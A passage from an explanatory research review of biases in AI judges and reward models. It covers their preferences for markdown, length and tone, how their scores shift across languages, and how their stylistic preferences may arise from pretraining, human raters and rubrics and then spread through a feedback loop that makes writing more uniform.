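| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Good formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the models chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time. With so few human judgments, the true human figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower, but the models with the strongest preference would still be far above it. Asking the models to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the preference but didn't remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

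The experiment did not test cultural differences directly, but a preference for headings and bullet points could have cultural effects. Headings and bullet points show readers how the parts of a text fit together, which Hinds thought was the writer's responsibility in English. An argument in *ki-sho-ten-ketsu* form would probably work badly as a bulleted list, because its third part is supposed to look out of place. If AI judges reward visible structure in general, and not just markdown, they would favour writers who spell out the connections. This is a guess, because Soumik tested only markdown against plain prose.

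The length test used 50 pairs in which the longer answer was nearly three times as long but added no new facts. The two highest scores are too large to be chance, but Claude's slight preference for shorter answers could be. In another 25 pairs, Soumik paired a complete answer with a truncated copy, and all five models chose the complete version at least 88 percent of the time. So even the models that favored padded answers could recognize useful detail.

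These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to favor length less. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five of their 2026 judges chose it less often, by 10 to 19 percentage points, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often. Using a different measure, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no bias toward longer answers in any of 21 judges. Writers who take longer to reach their point might therefore lose marks with a current judge, even if an older one would have favored them.

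Emotional tone had the largest effect in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment. For 150 mathematics and science questions, they used answers that a language model had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, the typical 2026 judge chose it 30 percent of the time, down from 97 percent. The angry version of one sum begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Both answers to each question were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, so an outburst like this may have removed its advantage. Emotion is also unusual in arithmetic. Some might be expected in a letter to parents about their children, and readers from different communities could disagree about how much.

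### Speeches and debates

Most of these experiments use short answers to factual or everyday questions. Debate speeches are closer to the arguments that teachers and debate judges assess. In Sternlicht and colleagues' experiment with debate speeches, some models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse.

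The stronger models gave low scores mainly to machine-generated speeches. The largest Qwen model gave speeches by human experts about 4 points out of 5, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the average human rating. Yet when Sternlicht and colleagues had the much newer GPT-4.1 write speeches on the same topics, strong AI judges rated them above those of the human experts. The new speeches may have been better, or the judges may have given higher scores to a style that language models share. That style includes opening with the thesis, which *Argument Collapse* (2026) found is more common in AI-written essays on public debates than in human ones. The AI-written essays also move sooner from supporting reasons to a proposal.

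Judging becomes harder when several people argue. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, had four models rank the arguments within debates, including the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. They compared these rankings with those from a formula that starts every argument at a strength of 0.5, raises it for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attack. A strong attack counts for more than a weak one. If someone objects that teachers miscounted the interruptions at the phone-ban school and nobody answers, the claim about interruptions drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

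With a plain instruction, the models' rankings barely correlated with the formula (0.11 on average for a set of 19 short debates). Adding worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46. The correlation was lower for long debates, at 0.33 and 0.28 for the two acts with more than 30 arguments, compared with 0.43 for the act with 11. Sanayei and colleagues also found that an argument's length and place in the debate influenced the rankings, though less with the more detailed instructions.

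The low correlations don't necessarily mean that the models judged badly. The formula doesn't account for what an argument says, so a silly point that nobody attacks keeps its score of 0.5, while an excellent one that is attacked once loses half its strength. A sensible human judge might also disagree with the formula. The effect of position is more worrying, because making a good point late doesn't weaken it.

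Tests of newer models acting as legal judges provide similar evidence. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the kind of argument that did best depended on whether it came first or last in a text. Gemini 3 Pro chose the side with more arguments only 43 percent of the time, while several Claude and DeepSeek models chose it slightly more than half the time. These results concern the order and number of reasons, and don't show the effect of moving the claim itself.

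### The missing experiment on thesis position

No published experiment seems to have given AI judges the same argument arranged in two culturally different ways, such as with the thesis first and with the thesis last. Research on "position bias" concerns which of two answers the judge reads first. That bias has nearly disappeared. The 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 when the answers swapped places. The order of sentences within each answer may still affect a judge's verdict even if the order of the answers does not.

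A good experiment would vary four things independently: whether the thesis comes first or last, whether the text signposts its steps, whether the claim is firm or hedged, and whether the evidence is strong or weak. That gives 16 versions of each argument. Varying the evidence would expose a judge that gives every text the same score, and would give an effect to compare the others against. If moving the thesis to the end lowers the score by 0.4 points and replacing the neighbouring school's figures with a rumour lowers it by 0.5, the judge is giving the position of a sentence nearly as much weight as the quality of the evidence.

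The number of topics matters more than the number of versions. If the effect of moving the thesis varied across topics with a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 90 topics to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 points. The texts should include both requests and essays, because the evidence that Chinese writers put reasons first comes mainly from letters of request.

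The judges should score each text alone and also compare versions in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. A preference like the one for confident answers may appear only when judges compare versions.

At least two panels of people should rate the same texts, and the researchers should record how each person learned to write. Nobody should read more than one version of the same argument. To measure soundness and persuasiveness separately, the people and the AI judges should each answer one question about how well the reasons support the claim and another about how convincing the text is.

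For a test in several languages, skilled writers should compose the arguments in each language instead of translating them from English, and other native speakers should check that each version sounds natural. Moving a thesis takes care even within one language. If an editor moves the first sentence of Version A to the end, the text opens with "There are three reasons" without saying for what. A writer could fix this with a new opening, as in Version B, but that changes more than the order. Researchers could therefore test one version with only the thesis moved and another rewritten to read well. If both lost marks, the position of the thesis would be the likely cause. If only the clumsy version did, the judge would be reacting to the editing.

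## How AI judges score the same content in different languages

Several groups have given AI judges the same text in different languages, though nobody seems to have tested them on the same argument with its thesis in different places. If a judge scores an argument 8 in English and 7 in a faithful Korean translation, the claim, the evidence and their order can't explain the difference. Language affected the judges in all of these experiments, but the languages that benefited varied.

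### What a translation can change

A translation keeps the reasons but may change the tone. Korean verb endings express a level of politeness that English leaves unspecified, idioms often have no equivalent, and hedges are easy to get wrong, as the clumsy Hindi templates showed. Untranslated text can have the same problem. For *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Chung and Freienthal had language models write customer-support conversations directly in Estonian. Native speakers found many of them too formal, with phrases that felt translated from English. One agent introduced himself as "Harald siin", literally "Harald here", where an Estonian would more likely say "I am Harald".

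An AI judge could give a translated text higher marks because it reads like a translation. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose between an answer written by a person and a version of it that a machine had translated into another language and back, testing 30 languages. GPT-4o showed little preference for the back-translated version in languages with plenty of training data, but a much stronger preference for it in languages with little.

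### Higher scores for languages with less training data

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), Ej Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that AI judges tend to score more generously in languages with less training data. They used English questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and *M-RewardBench* (2024), which has the same material in 22 other languages. Four prompted judges gave scores from 1 to 5, following instructions in the language of the answer. Four reward models, which take no instructions, gave scores on their own scales. The researchers analysed only the scores for the worse answers, because the better ones often scored too close to the top of the scale to show differences.

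The prompted judges gave average scores of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models gave their highest scores in Greek and their lowest in English. They tended to score a language higher the smaller its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (rank correlation −0.81). Indonesian was one exception, scoring nearly as low as English despite having much less text on the web. The researchers class all 23 languages as having a high or medium amount of training data, so the experiment doesn't cover languages with little, such as Yoruba.

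They also tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which they call frontier judges, although both date from 2025. Scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by 0.55 to 1.28 points, depending on the judge and the questions.

### Every pair ranked correctly, but different pass rates

Researchers often check a judge by its paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which it prefers the better text. This measure can't detect a judge that raises every score in one language by the same amount. Suppose a judge scores a strong and a weak argument on each of three topics, in English and in Hindi translation, and adds 1.5 points to every Hindi text. Its paired accuracy in Hindi would be the same as without the added points, because both texts in each pair gain equally.

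| Topic | English, strong | English, weak | Hindi, strong | Hindi, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Homework | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Uniforms | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The judge ranks all six pairs correctly. But if a text needs 6 points to pass, two of the six English texts and four of the six Hindi texts pass. The weak Hindi argument about phones passes, while the strong English argument about uniforms fails.

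Let q be the score a text would get if language made no difference, and b the bonus for its language. The bonus cancels when a judge compares two texts in the same language, because (q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b) = q₁ − q₂. If the pass mark is T, a text passes when q + b is at least T, so a Hindi text in the example needs a q of only 4.5.

Ej Zhou and colleagues compare this to restaurant ratings. A 3.5 on the Japanese site Tabelog often means an excellent restaurant, while a 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary. The two sites could still rank the same two restaurants in the same order.

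The researchers set one threshold at the median score for each reward model and type of question. On a set of deliberately difficult chat questions, the share of answers that passed differed by 43 percentage points between the most and least favoured languages. This figure seems to be an average over the four reward models, because one of them had a 44-point gap on safety questions, passing 23 percent of answers in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian. For a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse answer accepted the premise. It scored −4.51 in English and failed, but its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed, which is a problem for anyone who uses such scores as a safety filter.

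Paired accuracy was above 90 percent for only some judges and languages, although the researchers summarize it as above 90 percent. On ordinary chat and safety questions, the judges' averages ranged from 80 to 91 percent. The researchers' main point still holds, because pass rates differed by up to 34 points even among languages where accuracy was above 95 percent.

The researchers cut the gap in pass rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average by subtracting from each score the difference between its language's average and the overall average. This is equivalent to setting a separate pass mark for each language. The correction works because the texts are translations, so their average quality should be about the same in every language. If schools in one country submitted better essays than schools in another, the same correction would erase their advantage.

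### A preference for English in paired comparison

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Xiaolin Zhou, Luo and colleagues, January 2026) found that most judges leaned towards English answers over Hindi ones, although a judge that adds points for Hindi might be expected to do the opposite. The study used 11,478 exam questions in English and 14 professionally translated versions. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between the correct answer and an incorrect one, with instructions to ignore the language of the answers.

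When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than chance. Accuracy varied least between languages in mathematics and engineering, and most in subjects such as psychology and business. Arguments about school rules probably have more in common with psychology and business.

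The researchers then paired an English answer with one in another language. They measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct minus its accuracy when the other answer was correct. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time in the first case and 70 percent in the second has a 20-point preference for English. When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers. When the question was in the other language, judges differed. Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, still almost always preferred English, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always preferred the language of the question.

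### Whether familiar wording explains the preference

AI judges are known to favour text that they find predictable, and a model trained mostly on English might simply find English more predictable. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on what came before. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

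perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n]

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Xiaolin Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the perplexity of the two answers and the strength of the judge's preference, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation. For M-Prometheus, knowing the language improved the prediction most for Yoruba and much less for Chinese. Familiar wording therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. But perplexity is hard to measure fairly, since an answer can look surprising just because the judge would have phrased it differently. To address this, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers in each judge's own style, and they acknowledge that errors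 in this step could make perplexity seem less important than it is.

Ej Zhou and colleagues also examined predictability, but found that reward models gave higher scores to languages they were less certain about. They added up the surprise over a whole answer instead of averaging it per token. For one model, the total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the averages per token were almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Most of the difference in the totals therefore comes from models splitting Hebrew into more tokens. A reward model that favoured answers with more tokens could produce the same correlation even if uncertainty had no effect on its scores.

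Other measures do link uncertainty to higher scores. The researchers sampled five judgments of each answer from two of the prompted judges, and the judgments varied more in the languages that got higher scores. But language still predicted the reward models' scores after the researchers controlled for total surprise. Within a single language, three of the four reward models tended to give lower scores to more surprising chat answers, so uncertainty doesn't always raise a score.

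### Chinese and mixed-language comparisons

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, June 2026) introduced Judge-LS, a test of 419 instructions, each with two answers, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to preserve every mistake, translated everything into Chinese and into a natural mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges compared the answers in each version, in both orders. All figures in the table are percentages, and accuracy gives half credit for a tie.

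| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in the mixture | Verdicts that differ between English and Chinese | English verdicts that change with answer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 11.1 | 9.3 |

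Including the mixture, between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of verdicts differed from the English ones. Translating the texts into Chinese changed about as many verdicts as swapping the order of the answers. Answer order hardly affects the newest judges' verdicts, so these may also vary less across languages.

The changes were partly systematic. With GPT-4.1 mini, the published rates imply that translation into Chinese turned about 10 correct verdicts in 100 into wrong ones or ties, and corrected about 4. Translation errors may have caused some of these changes, because a translation that repairs or blurs a mistake also changes which answer is better. Yin relied on automatic checks, which flagged 19 items as risky. With those items excluded, 9.1 to 13.8 percent of verdicts still changed, but no bilingual reader checked the remaining translations.

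Yin also paired the English version of the better answer with its Chinese translation, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges declared a tie in 82 to 97.5 percent of cases. When they chose a winner, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku had the strongest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0 percent of cases and English in 2.6 percent. These judges were better at judging in English but did not systematically prefer English answers.

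### Agreement across languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how consistent five LLM judges were across languages, using five tasks together covering 25 languages. They treated each language as a rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among multiple raters. The average was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same verdicts in every language. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, despite its multilingual training.

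These kappa values make the judges look less consistent than they were, because Fu and Liu gave them only correct reference answers. When a judge accepts nearly every answer, its verdicts in two languages will usually match by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. On one task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 percent of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, but the kappa formula implies that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96 percent of the time. On another task, GPT-4o accepted 65.6 percent and had a kappa of 0.54, which works out to about 79 percent agreement.

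A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested a judge on six datasets and found it most consistent, with a kappa of 0.55, on one where only 56 percent of its verdicts were correct.

The effect of language on scores depends partly on the judge. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026), six models scored the same software projects out of 100 with prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o's average was 36 points above GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points below it in Spanish. In 7 of the 15 possible pairs of judges, the judge with the higher average in one language had the lower average in another. The researchers can correct for a judge that is unusually generous in one language by comparing it with the other judges. On a separate set of answers, this raised agreement with human preferences from 68.7 to 76.6 percent.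 But if every judge scores too high in Hindi by the same amount, correcting the error requires an outside standard such as human ratings.

Chung and Freienthal asked whether an AI judge ranks models in the same order in related languages. Six models wrote support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same settings, and GPT-5-mini scored them. The rankings were similar across languages for grammar, readability and fluency, with rank correlations of at least 0.70. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report correlations near zero or negative, and conclude that coherence judgments don't transfer between languages.

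The paper's own averages contradict that result, which would be important for arguments because they depend on how their parts connect. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the highest coherence scores in all three languages, followed by the larger Llama model and then Mixtral. Only models with similar scores change places. The correlation between the Estonian and Finnish scores, calculated from these averages, is 0.87. The models may also write some of these languages better than others, so even a real change in ranking could come from their writing rather than from the judge.

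### Why the results point in different directions

Differences between the judges can't explain the whole conflict, because Aya Expanse was a judge in both of the studies that disagree most. When it scored answers one at a time, it gave the worse answers a higher average in Hindi (4.32) than in English (3.84), but it nearly always favored English in paired comparisons between languages.

Whether a judge seems harsh or generous in a language may depend partly on the quality of the texts it scores. Suppose a judge gives scores closer to the middle of the scale in a language it understands less well. An excellent answer that would get 9 in English gets 7.5, and a poor one that would get 3 gets 4.5. Researchers who tested the judge only on correct answers would call it harsh in that language, while those who tested it only on worse answers would call it generous. However, Xiaolin Zhou and colleagues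 cite several earlier studies, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that texts scored one at a time get lower scores in languages with little data.

Ej Zhou and colleagues' results give this idea some support. The reward models' scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. One model ranked 99 percent of chat pairs correctly in English, 83 percent in Hindi and 74 percent in Hebrew. A constant bonus would not change the spread or the accuracy. The researchers could test the idea by also analysing scores for the better answers, which are already in the dataset.

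The two paired experiments also gave the judges different tasks. Yin's judges could declare a tie between equivalent answers, while Xiaolin Zhou and colleagues made theirs choose between a right answer and a wrong one. A judge's slight preference for English, or its habit of choosing the answer it understands better, would affect a forced choice much more. The experiments also used different languages. Chinese has plenty of training data, so a result for Chinese is weak evidence about Yoruba. Yin's Chinese versions were machine translations, so the slight preference for them could be a preference for translated text, although Zhang and colleagues found that preference to be weak in languages with plenty of data.

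### From language to style

None of these experiments shows whether AI judges favour one community's rhetorical norms. Most of the texts were chat answers, exam answers, software and support conversations, and translating an argument leaves its thesis in the same place in the text.

A style effect would appear in the gap between Versions A and B of the phone argument. Suppose that good writers have composed both versions in English and in Korean, and that two judges give these invented scores:

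| Judge and language | Version A | Version B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges, English | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| First judge, Korean | 8.6 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Second judge, Korean | 8.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |

The first judge gives higher scores in Korean but rewards directness equally in both languages. The second judge seems to give directness less weight in Korean, perhaps because it has learned that Korean readers accept a late thesis. But a judge that processes Korean poorly and keeps its scores near the middle would also show a smaller gap. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding a version with weaker evidence. If weak evidence lowers the score by 2 points in English and only 0.4 in Korean, the judge is less sensitive to everything in Korean. If it lowers the score by 2 points in both, the judge can distinguish good Korean arguments from bad ones and applies a different standard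 of style.

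## Where an AI judge's preferences come from and how they spread

If an AI judge prefers Version A of the phone argument, it may have learned this from the text it was trained on, from people's choices between answers, from a written rubric or from another judge. Developers who train chat models on its scores could then spread the preference to people who write with those models. Researchers have found evidence for several parts of this process, but most of that evidence concerns values and topics rather than how people arrange an argument.

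### The text a model starts from

An AI judge starts as a language model trained to predict a very large amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this pretraining affects the scores it later gives. Ten open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored forms of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored forms of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

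Across all ten models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models showed the same difference, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from the two families on identical data.

One-word answers are very different from essays, but a habit of stating the thesis early could survive later training in the same way. This is hard to check because the companies behind the leading models don't disclose their training text. The language of a prompt also affects a model's answers. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five models the same 20 advice questions in six languages and translated the answers into English. An AI judge could still match most answers to a culture associated with the original language.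 Jain and Chopra suspect this depends on how much text about each culture a model was trained on in each language, but they didn't test it.

### The people who supply preferences

Reward models also learn from people's choices between answers, and four papers describe who those people were. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) covers the raters for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers those for PRISM, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) covers those for Community Alignment, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers those for a dataset by the chipmaker Nvidia.

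| Pool | Raters | Where they came from | Language of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 40 | Mostly the United States and Southeast Asia | About 96% English |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | About 99% English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 34% English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | 77 countries and regions | About 20% in 13 languages other than English |

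Americans were a minority of the OpenAI raters who reported a nationality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites a survey that 19 of them answered, in which 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, or about four, four and three people. But OpenAI chose its raters partly by how closely their rankings matched its researchers', aiming for about 75 percent agreement. A Bangladeshi applicant who preferred arguments that state their thesis late would have been less likely to be hired if the researchers preferred it stated early. The paper acknowledges that the model was partly aligned to the researchers' preferences. It also reports that most comparisons came from a single rater, so the data can't show much about which raters disagreed with each other.

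For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited people more widely and gave them no guidelines about what makes a good answer. Participants talked with 21 models in 8,011 conversations and rated the replies. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of this could be chance, since even random groups of 100 participants ranked the top models quite differently. A model chosen by 100 white Americans seemed to suit the American sample as a whole, but it suited non-white participants less well than one chosen by a representative group of 100 Americans.

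PRISM can't show whether these people preferred different ways of arguing, because the models' instructions limited replies to 50 words. The sample also remained disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone took part in English.

### Preferences that raters cannot express

Before they collected Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in its five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers that reflected different values. Some were more traditional and others more secular, for example, and some stressed security and others self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. In English, the 21 models the researchers tested gave much more uniform answers. These were almost always secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

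This uniformity limits what anyone can learn from raters. If someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement and all the candidate replies are secular, a rater who would like a reply that mentions faith can only choose the secular one she dislikes least. When models produced four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time. The figure rose to 60 percent when the researchers had a model write four answers together and make their values diverse, which is the method they used for Community Alignment.

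The same problem could affect arguments. If all the candidate essays open with the thesis, a rater who prefers essays that build up to it can't express that preference. Recruiting raters from more countries would not help unless the essays also differed.

Researchers may also discard disagreement after they collect it. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people compared each pair of answers, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. This filter removes careless ratings, but it could also remove a minority's preferences. If three raters prefer an answer with an early thesis by two points, and two raters from another tradition prefer the other answer by two points, the published preference favors the early thesis by two points. The filter also explains part of the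 high agreement they report, a weighted kappa of 0.89.

An annotator pool's background doesn't reliably predict whose views a reward model will favour. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven reward models with responses to American opinion surveys. The models ranked demographic groups in similar orders (average correlation 0.67). Their scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, which few people would have guessed from where AI companies are based or whom they hire.

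### Rubrics and borrowed judgments

Written instructions can favour a style without mentioning culture. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to value clear language and to mark down "overly long or rambling answers". A rater who follows those instructions could mark down an argument in *ki-sho-ten-ketsu* form, even though most readers would agree with them. The OpenAI paper says the effect of different instructions needs more study.

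Some judges learn from other judges. In two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, GPT-4 chose between answers instead of people. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Developers then tested many reward models on RewardBench, where GPT-4 had also decided some of the correct answers. If GPT-4 preferred answers that state their thesis early for no good reason, a reward model trained on its choices could learn the same preference, which would raise its accuracy score on those test questions.

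### A feedback loop in five steps

A judge's preference could reinforce itself in this way:

1. An AI judge gives one style higher scores.
2. Developers train a chat model on those scores, and it uses the style more often.
3. People draft or complete their texts with the model, and their own writing moves toward the style.
4. Later models and judges learn from this writing and from the chat model's own text.
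5. The style is now more common, and because judges tend to favour predictable text, the next judge may score it higher still.

The mathematics of reward training shows how a small preference could grow. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training pursues reward instead of keeping the model close to its original behaviour. If an early thesis earns an extra reward of g, then:

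new odds of an early thesis = old odds × e^(β × g)

Suppose a model puts the thesis first in 60 percent of its essays, which is odds of 1.5, and β × g is 1. Training raises the odds to 4.1, or 80 percent of essays. If a second model learned only from those essays and went through the same training, it would reach 92 percent. A third model, trained the same way on the second model's essays, would reach 97 percent.

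Human writing can slow this trend. If people wrote half the essays used to train each new model, and still put the thesis first 60 percent of the time, the share of thesis-first essays would level off just below 89 percent. Human writing would slow the trend less if people copied the models. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula. Whether anything like this is happening depends on the evidence for each step.

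### Essays by people and by five models

The best evidence that judges favour a common style comes from *Argument Collapse*, a University of Maryland study. The researchers collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates, a series that ended in 2018, and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models from different companies then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

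Among the newspaper essays, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the researchers reduced each model's essays on a question to one representative argument, which left out the occasional unusual essay. The newspaper had also invited its writers, presumably because they would disagree. But even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'.

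The models also arranged their essays more uniformly. In newspaper essays, a supporting paragraph led straight to a proposal 29.4 percent of the time for the models and 12.3 percent for people. On yes-or-no questions, however, the models took a strong stand less often than people did (63.4 percent of essays, compared with 76.1 percent). The models usually state their thesis early but cautiously, which only partly matches the confident style that American handbooks recommend.

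The researchers then tested six AI judges. Two are the general reward models Skywork-V2 and ArmoRM. Two use prompts from the chatbot tests MT-Bench and WildBench, and another scores essays on the 15 qualities in Wachsmuth and colleagues' scheme. The last is a reward model for creative writing. The table shows the percentage of debates in which each judge favoured essays whose main argument other writers also used, and the percentage in which it favoured AI essays over human essays with an equivalent main argument.

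| Judge | Shared argument, human essays | Shared argument, AI essays | AI essay over human essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| ArmoRM | 67.0 | 66.3 | 100.0 |
| MT-Bench prompt | 64.3 | 69.4 | 89.3 |
| WildBench prompt | 70.3 | 64.0 | 89.5 |
| Argument quality | 62.0 | 63.7 | 96.2 |
| Creative-writing model | 59.3 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Five of the six judges clearly preferred the AI essays. The exception had been trained on preferences about creative writing, which suggests that whether a judge favors AI essays depends on its training.

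This supports the first step of the loop, but only for the models' style as a whole. The AI essays may have won because of their early thesis, their polish or their quality. Shared arguments may also be better on average, since several people thought of them independently. No human readers chose between the same essays, so the results don't show whether the judges' taste differs from ordinary readers'.

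The results also do not show that judges caused the convergence. The five models may have learned from much of the same text, which could make them write alike before any judge scored them. To test whether judges have this effect, researchers could train copies of one model with two judges that differ only in how they score a thesis stated early, then compare the copies' essays.

### Whether models learn a judge's taste

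Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with values instead of style. They used a judge based on GPT-4o to pick the answers closest to a chosen value, such as tradition, and trained Llama models on its choices. When the candidate answers were diverse, the judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' about 70 to 90 percent of the time. This shows that the models learned the judge's preferences, which the second step requires. It doesn't prove that people would see the change, because the same judge made the choices and measured the result.

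The trained models did little better than chance when the candidates were ordinary and similar. This suggests that the loop would slow down once nearly all of a model's essays looked alike, because the judge would have little to choose between. The loop would also be hard to reverse, since new raters with different tastes would have no other kind of essay to prefer.

### Indian and American writers with AI suggestions

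*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment, presented in 2025, that tested the third step. The participants were 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a celebrity, one about a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept or ignore them.

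Indian participants took about half of their final text from the AI's suggestions, and Americans took 42 percent. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means the same. AI brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing.

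A simple classifier also became less accurate at telling the two groups apart, falling from 90.6 to 83.5 percent over all the texts and from 82.9 to 60 percent for the emails. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time among the writers who used AI, so their emails were barely distinguishable. Corrected grammar is unlikely to explain this, because AI reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups.

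The experiment is good evidence that suggestions can make people's writing more alike. The evidence about direction is weaker, because both effects are small. The statistical tests also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the texts came from only 118 writers, so the results are less certain than they look. Nobody checked whether the participants kept writing this way after the suggestions stopped.

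Agarwal and colleagues also did not measure whether the request or the reasons came first in the emails, although a request for leave is the kind of text in which Kirkpatrick found that Chinese writers put their reasons first. Researchers could reread emails like these to see whether AI suggestions move the request ahead of the reasons.

### Back into the training data

AI judges are already trained on AI-written text. For example, the answers that raters compared for HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models. It is less clear how much AI-assisted writing enters the training data of later models through the web. *Argument Collapse* cites research showing that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer kinds of text, but developers can limit this by filtering their data or adding human writing.

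The last step, in which the style becomes more common among people in general, is an inference, because none of these studies followed public writing over time. Researchers could test this by labelling the paragraphs of opinion articles from successive years, as the Maryland team did for its essays, and checking whether the thesis has moved toward the top since chatbots became popular.

### Repetition in six languages

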